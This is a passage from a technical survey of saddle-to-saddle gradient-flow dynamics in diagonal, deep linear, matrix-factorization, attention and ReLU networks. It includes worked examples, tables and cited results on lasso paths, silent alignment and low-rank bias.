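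The discontinuity was also the main obstacle in the proof, because in rescaled time the speed during a jump grows without bound. Pesme and Flammarion solved this by measuring time as the time elapsed plus the distance travelled. The coefficients then never move faster than speed 1, so a limit exists and includes the curves that connect the saddles. Along these curves, β_i changes at a rate proportional to −|β_i|·g_i.

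The theorem guarantees that the path appears for small enough α, but it gives no rate, so it doesn't determine how small α must be. In the paper's simulations, the match deteriorated quickly after each saddle. The plots that show clean steps use extremely small α. The seven-input experiment started from α = 10⁻¹²⁰, whereas the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

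The two-input example shows why ordinary values of α are not small enough to produce a clear plateau. The first coefficient takes about 11 units of ordinary training time to rise from 10% to 90% of 0.2, whatever the value of α. The algorithm predicts that the subsequent stay lasts 1.67·ln(1/α), which is 7.7 units at α = 0.01, 23 at α = 10⁻⁶ and 460 at α = 10⁻¹²⁰. At α = 0.01 the second coordinate is due to leave zero before the first has settled, so there is no plateau.

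The proof requires the inputs to be in general position, a mild condition that rules out exact coincidences between them and holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) removes this condition by treating the limit as a mirror flow whose potential is the ℓ1 norm, but its convergence result holds on average over time instead of at every moment away from the jumps. The restriction to the square loss matters more. Pesme and Flammarion expect the result to hold for other convex losses with a unique minimum for each example, but they could not prove that the coefficients stay bounded.

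The order in which coordinates are learned depends on the starting weights as well as the data, but the starting weights matter only through how they scale with α. If each u_i starts at a fixed multiple of α, the limit does not change. If u_i starts at α^(k_i) instead, the threshold for coordinate i moves from 1 to k_i. With two uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1 and target coefficients 2 and 1, the larger coefficient normally enters first, at rescaled time 0.5. If its weight starts at α³ and the other's at α, it enters at 1.5, after the smaller one has entered at 1.

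For well-behaved data, the algorithm adds one coordinate at a time. Suppose that only r of the inputs affect the output and that any 2r columns of the data matrix are nearly orthogonal and of equal length (the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing). If the nonzero coefficients also differ enough in size, Pesme and Flammarion show that the algorithm takes exactly r steps. Coefficient i enters at about τ = 1/|β*_i|, close to its final value, and never switches off. For β* = (4, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), the jumps occur near τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. However, the proof requires the columns to be very close to orthogonal. In this example, the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products would have to lie within about 2% of 1.

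### Why the steepest exit is the wrong guide

Some accounts of saddle-to-saddle dynamics predict the next solution from the saddle alone, by following the direction in which the loss curves downwards most steeply until the next saddle. At a saddle of a diagonal network, this is the direction of the absent coordinate with the largest |g_i|. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this procedure amounts to orthogonal matching pursuit, an older greedy method that adds the coordinate with the largest slope and refits. Orthogonal matching pursuit does not always end at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, so it cannot describe gradient flow.

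The two rules disagree in the following three-input problem. Let every input have strength 1 on its own (ones on the diagonal of M), let inputs 1 and 2 overlap by 0.5, and let input 3 overlap with neither. Let the pull at the origin be (1, 0.9, 0.6). Coordinate 1 enters at τ = 1 with a coefficient of 1, which reduces the pull on coordinate 2 from 0.9 to 0.4. Coordinate 3, with a pull of 0.6, is now the steepest exit.

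But coordinate 2 has had almost as strong a pull as coordinate 1 throughout the first stay. Its q is already 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 takes 0.25 units. Coordinate 3 is only at 0.6 and needs 0.67 units. The network therefore moves to (0.73, 0.53, 0), with a loss of 0.18, whereas the steepest-exit rule predicts (1, 0, 0.6), with a loss of 0.107. Both paths end at the same place here, but gradient flow visits a worse solution on the way.

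The rule fails because it treats all the absent coordinates as equally small. At α = 10⁻⁶, when the network arrives at (1, 0, 0), coordinate 2 has a size of about 0.03 and coordinate 3 a size of about 10⁻⁵. Coordinate 2 grows more slowly, but it is more than three orders of magnitude larger, which outweighs the difference in growth rates. The next coordinate to appear therefore depends both on the growth rates, which the curvature at the saddle gives, and on the sizes left over from the time spent near earlier saddles, which q records.

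The greedy method also predicts the wrong path in the two-input example. At the second jump, it refits without sign constraints and goes straight from (0.2, 0) to (−0.2, 2), skipping the solution where the network spends most of its time.

### Training time as a lasso penalty

The lasso is a standard method in statistics that minimizes L(β) + λ·‖β‖₁. When λ is large, every coefficient is zero. As λ decreases, coefficients become nonzero and their values change. The solutions for all values of λ form the lasso path. Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm resembles the standard procedure for computing this path, and the key condition explains why.

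For a squared loss, the gradient is linear in β. The integral of the gradient up to time τ is therefore τ times the gradient at the average solution β̄, the mean of everything visited so far. Dividing the key condition by τ gives

−∇L(β̄(τ)) ∈ (1/τ)·∂‖β(τ)‖₁.

The lasso solution satisfies the same equation with λ = 1/τ, except that the same solution appears on both sides, while the network has its average on the left and its current solution on the right. If no coordinate ever switches off or changes sign, the current signs are compatible with the average, so the average is exactly a lasso solution. Rescaled training time τ then corresponds to 1/λ, and stopping early is equivalent to a stronger penalty.

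Berthier proved the first version of this in 2022 and was also the first to prove that a diagonal network's path converges to a sequence of jumps. The proof requires every input to correlate positively with the output and no two inputs to correlate positively with each other. Under these conditions coefficients only grow, so none returns to zero. The conditions also exclude problems with more inputs than examples.

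If the inputs are negatively correlated and all coefficients start at the same size ε, the time to reach the minimum, divided by ln(1/ε), approaches the largest of the ratios (M⁻¹1)_i/(M⁻¹r)_i, where 1 is a vector of ones and r is the pull at the origin. For M = ((1, −0.5), (−0.5, 1)) and r = (1, 0.5), the ratios are 1.2 and 1.5, and the second coordinate enters at about 1.5 ln(1/ε). Without the first coordinate, it would enter at about 2 ln(1/ε), because with negatively correlated inputs each coordinate that enters increases the pull on the others.

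Even in diagonal linear networks, coordinates do not necessarily enter in order of importance. In one of Berthier's simulations with four inputs, the last coordinate to enter had the second-largest final coefficient and reduced the loss the most.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2026) extended the connection to general data. The connection is exact when 1/λ times the lasso solution is monotone, meaning each coordinate only rises or only falls as λ decreases. In the matching network, this product is the running total of the solutions visited, so a coordinate reverses direction only when its coefficient changes sign. Without monotonicity, the average solution is only approximately optimal for the lasso, and the theorem bounds the gap by a measure of how far the path's coordinates reverse direction. The bound jumps when a coordinate reverses and then shrinks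 again as training continues.

In 1,000 random problems with four inputs and three examples, 76% of the lasso paths satisfied the condition. In the instances Berthier plotted, the average solution's lasso objective was at most 4% above the minimum, and the gap was about ten times smaller in the monotone cases.

The two-input example is one of the exceptions. In the lasso path, coordinate 1 enters at 1/λ = 5 and coordinate 2 at 6.67, as in the network. Coordinate 1 then shrinks gradually to zero at 8.33 in the lasso path, whereas the network drops it in a single jump at 6.67. Coordinate 1 returns with a negative sign at 25 in the lasso path and at 23.3 in the network. Just before the network's last jump, at 23.3, its average is (0.014, 1.143) and the corresponding lasso solution is (0, 1.171). The average still includes a small contribution from the network's earlier positive coefficient,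 and its lasso objective is 1.6% above the minimum.

### Starting from pretrained weights

So far every run has started near zero. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a model already trained on another task. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out how this changes the path. They kept the pretrained coefficients fixed and let the imbalance between the layers, u_i² − v_i², shrink to zero.

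The formula that links q_i to its coefficient gives |q_i| = 1 for any coefficient of ordinary size. For inherited coordinates, q_i therefore starts at 1 or −1, according to the coefficient's sign, and for all others it starts at 0. Training immediately refits the inherited coordinates, which can shrink to zero but cannot change sign. After that the algorithm runs as before. The pretrained magnitudes do not affect the limiting path, which depends only on which coordinates were nonzero and on their signs.

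A missing coordinate must move a distance of 1 in q before it can enter, and one with the wrong sign must move 2. Among the solutions that fit the data exactly, gradient flow favors the one with the smallest total penalty, which weights each |β_i| by the same distances: 1 for a new coefficient, 0 for an inherited one that keeps its sign, and 2 for an inherited one that reverses its sign.

The following table applies their algorithm to the two-input problem, whose solution is (−0.2, 2).

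| Inherited coordinates | Visited solutions before the final one | Rescaled time to the final solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 1.6) | 23.3 |
| First, with the wrong sign | (0.2, 0), (0, 1.6) | 25 |
| First, with the right sign | (0, 0), (0, 1.6) | 16.7 |
| Second, with the right sign | (0, 1.6) | 8.3 |
| Both, with the right signs | None | 0 |

A wrong sign is worse here than no pretraining. Even when the first coordinate has the right sign, the initial refit sets β₁ to zero, because without the second coordinate the data favour a positive β₁, which the sign constraint forbids. The inherited sign still saves time because q₁ starts on the correct side.

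Declèves and colleagues show that, under stronger conditions, the trajectory keeps the correct inherited coordinates, corrects the wrong signs and finds the missing coordinates before it adds any new irrelevant one. The conditions are independent, normally distributed inputs, true coefficients of comparable size, limited noise and enough examples. Since the network would eventually fit the noise, they add a rule that stops training when the slope of the next new coordinate is too small to distinguish from chance.

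Pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed. Without noise, k + f + m·ln(d) examples suffice, up to a constant factor, where k of the d inputs matter, f irrelevant coordinates are inherited from pretraining, and m relevant ones are missing or have the wrong sign. With 10,000 inputs of which 50 matter, this comes to about 510 without pretraining and 96 if pretraining has correctly identified 45 of them and no irrelevant ones. With noise, the proof needs additional terms m² + m·f, which are conjectured to be an artefact of the proof method.

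This kind of training handles irrelevant inherited coordinates poorly. Because these coordinates are not penalized, they may remain in the stopped solution, and more data does not generally remove them. A lasso with a reduced but nonzero penalty on the inherited coordinates removes them, but someone has to choose the penalties.

### Where the picture breaks for matrices

A diagonal network learns along fixed coordinate axes. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien examined the closest matrix analogue, a mirror flow on symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. The potential is the trace of X log X − X, an entropy of the eigenvalues, and the flow starts from a tiny multiple of the identity. A negative semidefinite matrix W takes the place of q. In the limit, X minimizes the loss using only the directions in which W has reached zero.

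As with coordinates, the rank of X grows in jumps when a new direction becomes available. Between jumps, however, the available directions can rotate, and X then drifts at a fixed rank, even in rescaled time, instead of resting at one point. The path therefore has slow and fast stretches, but the slow stretches are not visits to saddles.

Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien analyze this mirror flow, not the training of networks that multiply full matrices, whose path is known to be hard to describe. Diagonal networks are a special case of both the mirror flow and full-matrix networks, so they advise caution in extending results from diagonal networks to matrix factorization or other architectures. Later work has extended the diagonal analysis to simplified transformers, but only under stronger assumptions about the trajectory.

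## Deep linear networks: one rank at a time

A fully connected linear network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, or a longer product, with full weight matrices. With whitened inputs, the directions that training can switch on one by one come from the data rather than the architecture. The singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix gives the directions and strengths s_k of these modes. Saxe and colleagues showed that training then reduces to one copy of the two-weight model per mode, as long as the weights start out aligned with those directions. Real networks start from random weights, so theorists have since worked on removing that condition.

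### Splitting the network into modes

Let a_k be the vector of weights that carries input direction k to the hidden units, and b_k the vector that carries the hidden units to output direction k. The network then has strength a_k·b_k in mode k, and a_k·b_j measures how much of input direction k ends up in the wrong output direction j. In these terms the loss is

L = ½ Σ_k (s_k − a_k·b_k)² + ½ Σ_{j≠k} (a_k·b_j)².

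The first sum makes a_k and b_k grow and turn toward each other. The second pushes the vectors of different modes apart and couples all the equations. Saxe and colleagues removed the coupling by choosing initial weights for which a_k and b_k point the same way and each mode has its own direction among the hidden units, perpendicular to the others. Every product in the second sum is then zero and stays zero, so the lengths of a_k and b_k obey the two-weight equations with slope s_k.

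Suppose the target has strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, and every product a_k·b_k starts at a₀ = 10⁻⁶. By the half-learning formula for the two-weight model, these strengths are half learned at times of about 2.5, 6.9 and 13.1, respectively. The table shows the network between those times.

| Time | Mode 1 (target 3) | Mode 2 (target 1) | Mode 3 (target 0.5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 0.000003 | 5.12 |
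| 4.5 | 3.000 | 0.008 | 0.00009 | 0.617 |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.998 | 0.021 | 0.115 |
| 20 | 3.000 | 1.000 | 0.4995 | below 0.000001 |

At t = 4.5 the network computes only the target's strongest mode, and at t = 10 it computes every mode except the weakest. Keeping the k strongest modes of a matrix's singular value decomposition gives the closest rank-k matrix in squared error, so each solution the network visits here is the best one of its rank.

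Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with 32 hidden units, starting from small random weights, to map 32 uncorrelated inputs to 1,000 output features. They generated the features from a branching tree with five levels. The network learned each mode somewhat later than the formula predicts. In the linear network, interference between modes, the second sum in the loss, accounts for the delay.

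### Silent alignment

It is not obvious that random weights should come anywhere near the special start. They do so because near the origin the network's output is negligible, and the error it has to correct is simply the target matrix T. If hidden unit i has incoming weights u_i and outgoing weights v_i, then approximately

dv_i/dt = T·u_i,  du_i/dt = Tᵀ·v_i.

The part of these weights along mode k grows like e^(s_k·t). All hidden units obey the same equations, so they turn toward the strongest mode and differ only in size and sign. With strengths 3 and 1, the part along the first mode grows by a factor of e^(2t) relative to the part along the second. This factor is about 20 at t = 1.5, when the loss of the network in the table has fallen by less than 1%.

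Zhang and colleagues calculated how complete this alignment is when the loss drops. If the starting weights have size ε, then by the time the component along the strongest mode reaches order 1, everything else is of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.001, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, this is 0.01, and the network is close to rank 1. For s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 2.7 it is 0.5, so the second mode is comparable in size to the first, and the plateau that would follow the one at the origin disappears. They expect the same equations to apply near later saddles, with T replaced by the part of the target that the network has not yet learned, but their argument for this is heuristic.

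Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named the effect "silent alignment" in 2022 because the loss does not reveal it. The most complete account, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026), analyzes a network with fewer hidden units than inputs. The second layer starts at zero, and the hidden units start with perpendicular random incoming weights of length √(2ρ). For whitened inputs, training from this start has an exact solution. At any fixed time, the network's matrix divided by ρ approaches a fixed matrix as ρ goes to 0, so the network's matrix vanishes while its directions approach limits that do not depend on ρ. The squared distance between its k leading directions and those of the target shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t). Alignment therefore takes a fixed amount of time, while the modes take a time proportional to ln(1/ρ) to become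 visible, so the gap widens as ρ shrinks.

Martin and colleagues then show that mode i activates when t/ln(1/ρ) passes 1/(2s_i), which they present as a restatement of known results. Their weights are about √ρ in size, so ln(1/ρ) is twice ln(1/α), and the activation time is 1/s_i in the rescaled time used for diagonal networks. For the example above, with α = 0.001, this gives unscaled times of 2.3, 6.9 and 13.8, compared with the exact 2.5, 6.9 and 13.1. The difference, ln(s_i)/(2s_i), does not depend on α, so it vanishes in rescaled time as α shrinks.

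Martin and colleagues give a new analysis of very large networks, in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units, outputs and modes all grow in proportion. The mode strengths then become closely spaced, and the loss falls smoothly instead of in steps. At each moment the network has learned every mode stronger than a threshold of 1/(2s), where s = t/ln(1/ρ), and this threshold falls continuously. The network still learns its modes in order of strength, but it doesn't stay at any saddle. A network can therefore learn mode by mode while its loss curve is smooth, just as its weights can change rapidly while the curve is flat. Martin and colleagues add that someone who tunes the learning rate by watching the loss might disturb the alignment without noticing.

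### Correlated inputs

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, replaced the whitening assumption with a weaker one, that the input correlations and the input-output correlations share the same input directions. If the inputs have variance λ_i along direction i, the network still learns that direction at rescaled time 1/s_i, but its final coefficient there is s_i/λ_i. The growth rate near the origin depends only on s_i, because λ_i matters only once the network's output is no longer negligible.

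A linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input through two layers, satisfies the assumption exactly. Its s_i equals λ_i, so it learns the directions in which the inputs vary most, the principal components, one after another. In an experiment with 20-dimensional inputs built from five components, the two-layer network's total learned strength rose almost like a step function, while a model with a single weight matrix learned the components together.

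Gidel and colleagues also measured how far real data depart from the assumption, on a scale from 0 to 1. The departure was 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a reduced version of ImageNet. The departure from whitened inputs was about 0.7 on all three.

They conclude that between times 1/s_k and 1/s_{k+1} the network computes the best fit of rank k. This holds for whitened inputs and for autoencoders, but not in general, because the order of learning depends only on s_i, while fitting direction i lowers the loss by s_i²/(2λ_i). Suppose that s = (2, 1) and λ = (4, 0.25). The network learns the first direction at rescaled time 0.5 and the second at 1. The first lowers the loss by 0.5 and the second by 2, so the best fit of rank 1 uses the second direction, and the network never visits it. Between the two times, the network visits a critical point of the rank-1 problem with a higher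 loss.

Gidel and colleagues also proved that the modes arrive in sequence under gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, provided the rate is small compared with both the largest strength and the gaps between strengths. A direct proof was needed because the argument that small steps stay near gradient flow covers only a fixed stretch of time, while the plateaus grow without limit as α shrinks. For strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, any rate below about 0.17 is small enough. For strengths 3 and 2.9, their conditions require a rate below about 0.006.

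### How small the start must be

All these results describe the limit of vanishing initialization, so they leave open how small an initialization must be in practice. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) calls the learning of two modes incremental if the stronger one reaches a chosen large fraction of its final value while the weaker one is still below a chosen small fraction of its own. In the paper's model, each coefficient is the N-th power of one weight, which matches one mode of an N-layer network with an aligned initialization.

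For two layers, the logistic formula gives the threshold. Let the weaker mode have strength 1 and the stronger one strength r, and require the stronger mode to reach 90% before the weaker passes 10%. The starting product a₀ must then satisfy approximately

ln(1/a₀) ≥ (ln(9r) + r·ln 9)/(r − 1).

The right side grows without bound as r approaches 1, so the required starting weight becomes exponentially small. For three or more layers, Gissin and colleagues proved bounds in which it shrinks only as a power of r − 1. The table gives the largest starting weight in each case at which the network still learns the two modes separately.

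| Ratio of strengths r | Two layers | Three layers (lower and upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.02 to 0.17 |
| 1.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.005 to 0.05 |

When the modes' strengths differ by a factor of 3, depth makes little difference. When they differ by 10%, a two-layer network learns the modes separately only if its initial weights are impractically small, while a three-layer network does so from ordinary small weights but takes longer. Gissin and colleagues proved a similar exponential condition for gradient descent with finite steps on two-layer networks.

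This comparison assumes an aligned start, and it is less clear how alignment works in deeper networks. According to Martin and colleagues, simulations by Atanasov and colleagues showed that in deeper networks with a single output, alignment still comes before growth, but no longer on a separate timescale. There is no rigorous account for deeper networks yet.

### The first path and the later ones

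Jacot and colleagues dropped the assumptions of whitened inputs and an aligned start. Their loss can be any smooth convex function of the product matrix W_L⋯W₁, as long as the zero matrix does not minimize it. They scale a random Gaussian initialization by α and let α go to 0. If the gradient of the loss at the zero matrix has a single largest singular value, the large network leaves the origin along the path of a network with one hidden unit per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden units that doesn't affect the output. The path ends at a critical point of the one-unit network, which is usually a saddle of the large network.

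For networks with two or three weight matrices, this happens with probability 1. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues could prove only that the probability is at least 1/2, because they could not rule out the network getting stuck at the degenerate saddle at the origin. They believe the true probability is 1.

The theorem keeps the width fixed and shrinks the weights. Increasing the width w has a similar effect when the weights' initial variance is w^(−γ) with γ above 1, because the distance from the start to the nearest saddle then shrinks like w^(−(γ−1)/2). At γ = 2, a network of width 100 with weights of about 0.01 starts at a distance of order 0.1 from the nearest saddle. Starting ten times closer requires a width of 10,000.

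The rest of the sequence is only a conjecture. Jacot and colleagues expect the network to leave each later saddle along the path of a network with one more hidden unit per layer. If so, small-start training amounts to a greedy algorithm:

1. Start at the zero matrix and find the strongest singular direction of the gradient of the loss.
2. Add a tiny rank-1 component in that direction, which takes one more hidden unit per layer, and train to convergence.
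3. If the gradient is still not zero, return to its strongest direction and repeat.

Li, Luo and Lyu had described the same procedure in 2020 under the name "greedy low-rank learning". According to Jacot and colleagues, the two papers prove almost the same thing for two layers. For deeper networks, Li, Luo and Lyu also need the layers to start in balance. Both papers prove only the first step without further assumptions. For the later steps, Li, Luo and Lyu assume that as the network approaches the next saddle, its leftover weights have more than a negligible component along the steepest way out. The random start ensures this at the origin, but at a later saddle the leftover weights depend on the earlier training. Jacot and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the weights near each saddle, but this changes the algorithm. Deeper networks are also harder to analyze because, unlike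 at the origin, the loss near a rank-1 saddle curves upwards in some directions and is flat to high order in others.

Diagonal networks show that bad approaches exist. Suppose the loss of a two-layer network depends only on the diagonal entries of W₂W₁. Row i of W₂ and column i of W₁ then each change at a rate proportional to the other, with the same factor g_i, and each diagonal entry follows the equation of a diagonal network's coefficient, even from a random start. In the three-input problem used earlier to test the steepest-exit rule, this network therefore leaves its first saddle toward the second coordinate, whereas the greedy algorithm would choose the third.

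This failure depends on the singular directions of the gradient staying fixed. In most problems they turn between one saddle and the next, so the largest leftover has some component along the new steepest direction, and the network should follow the greedy choice for small enough α. The greedy description should therefore hold for typical problems, though the diagonal case is a reason not to expect it for all of them.

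### Matrix sensing

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The network is a product of matrices, and the loss compares its measurements with the true ones. Gissin and colleagues solved the idealized case in which the loss depends on the whole target matrix and every layer starts as a multiple of the identity. In this case, the singular values obey the same equations as their simple model.

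With a limited number of measurements, the gradient no longer exactly equals the difference between the network's matrix and the target. It is still close if the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property, which here means that they nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. The modes then interfere only weakly. Under such a condition, Jin, Li, Lyu, Du and Lee (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer symmetric factorization, from a small initialization, comes close to the best fit of rank 1, then of rank 2, and so on until it recovers the target. Their analysis also covers networks too narrow to represent the target.

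This is the clearest case of a proof that covers the later saddles without assuming an aligned initialization or full observation of the target, but it requires measurements that behave almost like full observation.

### Matrix completion

In matrix completion, each measurement is a single entry, and the learner has to fill in the others. The restricted isometry property fails here because a matrix with one nonzero entry has rank 1, yet all its measurements are zero if that entry is not observed.

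The modes do not decouple either. The gradient is the error matrix with zeros in place of the unobserved entries, and its singular directions are generally different from those of the target and change as the network learns. A 3 × 3 example shows the effect. Suppose that the learner sees the six off-diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix,

M₁₂ = M₁₃ = 1,  M₂₃ = 0.1,

and nothing on the diagonal. With the diagonal set to zero, the observed matrix has singular values of about 1.47, 1.37 and 0.10. The largest is unique, so the theorem of Jacot and colleagues applies, and a two-layer network leaves the origin along the path of a one-unit network. By symmetry this network computes a matrix z·zᵀ with z = (x, y, y), and up to constants its loss is

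2(xy − 1)² + (y² − 0.1)².

The vector z starts in the direction (0.69, 0.51, 0.51). Apart from the origin, the loss has only one critical point up to sign, at x = √10 and y = √0.1. The path ends there, with z in the direction (0.99, 0.10, 0.10). With whitened inputs and an aligned start, the direction of a mode would have stayed fixed throughout.

The loss is zero at the end of the path, so a single rank-1 step completes training. The network has filled in the diagonal with 10, 0.1 and 0.1.

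### Rank or norm

In diagonal networks, small initialization leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a factorized matrix finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm as the initialization shrinks to zero. They proved this for commuting measurement matrices, as Gidel and colleagues recount, and later work confirmed it under the restricted isometry property.

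The 3 × 3 example contradicts the general conjecture. The network's matrix has a nuclear norm of 10.2. The matrix with 2, 0.9 and 0.9 on the diagonal fits the six observed entries just as well, but its nonzero singular values are 3 and 0.8, so it has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 3.8. It is also smaller in every other norm that depends only on the singular values. It has no negative eigenvalues, so the comparison holds in the symmetric setting of the conjecture too. Li, Luo and Lyu used greedy low-rank learning to construct counterexamples of this kind.

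Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2 × 2 example to show that no other norm describes the bias either. The learner sees W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and has to fill in W₁₁. Setting W₁₁ = 0 would give a perfect fit with small entries. Under gradient flow from balanced layers, however, the determinant of the product cannot reach zero in finite time, so it keeps its sign. If it starts out positive, W₁₁·W₂₂ always exceeds W₁₂·W₂₁. Once all three observed entries are correct to within 0.01, W₁₁ must therefore have a magnitude of at least 98. As the loss goes to zero, that magnitude goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix. Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer and closer to rank 1. When the observed entries are within 0.01, changing W₂₂ by less than 0.01 would already make the determinant zero.

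The experiments of Jacot and colleagues fit this picture. On their 30 × 30 completion task, the lazy networks that performed badly ended with matrices of almost full rank. Networks with small initialization recovered the rank-1 target, but that target also has a modest nuclear norm, so their success could reflect a preference for either low rank or low nuclear norm. The constructed examples distinguish between these explanations and favour low rank.

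Rank is not always the right description. When the loss depends only on the diagonal entries, the measurement matrices commute, and the nuclear norm result of Gunasekar and colleagues applies. A rank-1 matrix can have any diagonal, so low rank alone does not constrain which diagonal the network learns, whereas having the smallest ℓ1 norm does.

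## Which nonlinear networks move from saddle to saddle

Many nonlinear networks show the same plateaus and drops in loss, even though they have no singular modes to learn in order. Zhang and colleagues found two ways that small starting weights can keep such a network near an invariant manifold, where it behaves like a narrower network. How a unit's output varies with its incoming weights determines which of the two applies.

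### The strongest direction or the largest unit

When a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights, the mechanism is silent alignment. In every unit, the weight component along the data's strongest direction outgrows the others, so the weight matrix becomes nearly rank one.

If the output is quadratic in the incoming weights, a unit that starts larger also grows at a higher relative rate. The simplest equation of this kind is

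v′ = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

The table follows two such units until the larger one reaches 1. The last column gives the smaller unit's size at the same point under v′ = v, the linear case.

| Starting values | Time | Smaller unit, v′ = v² | Smaller unit, v′ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 499 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 0.0011 and 0.001 | 908 | 0.011 | 0.91 |
| 0.0002 and 0.0001 | 4,999 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
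| 0.00011 and 0.0001 | 9,090 | 0.0011 | 0.91 |

Linear growth keeps the ratio between the units constant, but under quadratic growth a unit that starts 10% larger than another becomes about ninety times larger, or about nine hundred times larger if both start ten times closer to zero. Quadratic growth therefore produces sparse weights, with one large unit and many tiny ones.

Actual quadratic units behave in the same way. For a unit that computes v·u²·z, where the data feature z has correlation s with the target, the weights near the origin follow v′ = s·u² and u′ = 2s·v·u. The difference u² − 2v² stays constant, so if it starts at zero, v′ = 2s·v². Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to vectors of weights with random starts of size ε. When one unit reaches order 1, the others are still of order ε. They conjecture that the gap between units is at least as wide for outputs of higher degree,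 and a simulation with cubic units is consistent with this.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the way a deeper network's weights grow depends only on the weights that belong to a single unit. A three-layer linear network and a linear attention layer both multiply three weight matrices. In the linear network, the units of the second hidden layer share the first matrix and each has its own incoming weight vector, so they predict low-rank growth. In the attention layer, each unit has its own copy of all three matrices. Their simulations of deep networks fit the conjecture.

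### Attention heads, one at a time

The units of an attention layer are its heads. A head uses query and key weights to compare every pair of inputs, mixes the inputs according to the results, and applies value weights to the mixture. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which turns the comparisons into proportions. Its output is then quadratic in the query and key weights taken together, so the head with the largest initial weights should outgrow the others.

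In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one head had sizeable weights during the intermediate plateau while the rest were near zero, and the network later converged to a solution with two heads. Merging the query and key weights into one matrix removes the staircase, because a single head can then fit the whole target and there is no simpler solution for the network to pause at.

The attention weights may also start moving later than the rest of a model. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model by linearizing it around successive saddles. In the first stage, the two weight matrices outside the attention block grow along a single direction over a time proportional to ln(1/ε). Meanwhile, the query and key matrices stay at size ε because the linear term in their equations is zero at the origin.

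### Two conditions

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The path out of each saddle must closely follow an invariant manifold with only a few more effective units than the saddle has, and the starting weights must lie near an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than a perfect fit needs. Large random weights fail the second condition, and so does an architecture in which one unit is enough for a perfect fit, such as a linear network with a single output.

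Networks with tanh units fail the first condition. Since tanh(z) is close to z for small z, their weights become rank one early in training, as in a linear network. But rank-one weights are not an invariant manifold of a tanh network. If two tanh neurons have incoming weights u and 2u, the second gives about twice the output of the first while their inputs are small, so one neuron could replace both. Once the input to the first neuron reaches 1, their outputs are 0.76 and 0.96, and no single neuron can replace them. Nothing therefore keeps the network near the one-neuron solution.

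A tanh network has another suitable manifold, where all but a few units are silent, but training does not stay near it because all the units grow together. Zhang and colleagues also tried the activation z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero. With this activation, one unit outgrows the rest, the others stay almost silent, and the network moves from saddle to saddle. So a smooth, non-polynomial activation does not by itself prevent saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They conclude that tanh networks probably lack these dynamics in general.

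### ReLU networks with orthogonal inputs

ReLU units fall between these cases. Their output scales with their incoming weights, so neurons with proportional weights can act as one, but each neuron responds only to the examples that give it a positive input. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) follows training from start to finish for two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are perpendicular to each other.

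Their illustration has two examples, x = −0.5 with output −1 and x = 2 with output 1. A constant second input of 1 serves as a bias, which makes the inputs (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), and these are perpendicular. While the weights are tiny, each neuron turns towards the average of the inputs on which it is active, weighted by their outputs. Neurons with a positive outgoing weight line up with ½(2, 1), a vector of length 1.118. Those with a negative outgoing weight line up with ½(−0.5, 1), of length 0.559. Each group then grows along its own direction like the two-weight model, with that length as its strength, so the positive group finishes first. The network reaches a saddle where it computes

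f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)/5,

which is correct at x = 2 and zero at x = −0.5. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and waits there until the negative group has grown.

The strengths imply that the network should leave the second saddle about twice as late as the first. In a simulation by Boursier and colleagues with 60 neurons and initial weights of about 10⁻⁷, the network left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. The final function is a straight line of slope 0.8 between the two points, with slope 0.4 on either side. An earlier conjecture was that a network would learn a straight line wherever one fits, but this bent function needs smaller weights than a straight line does.

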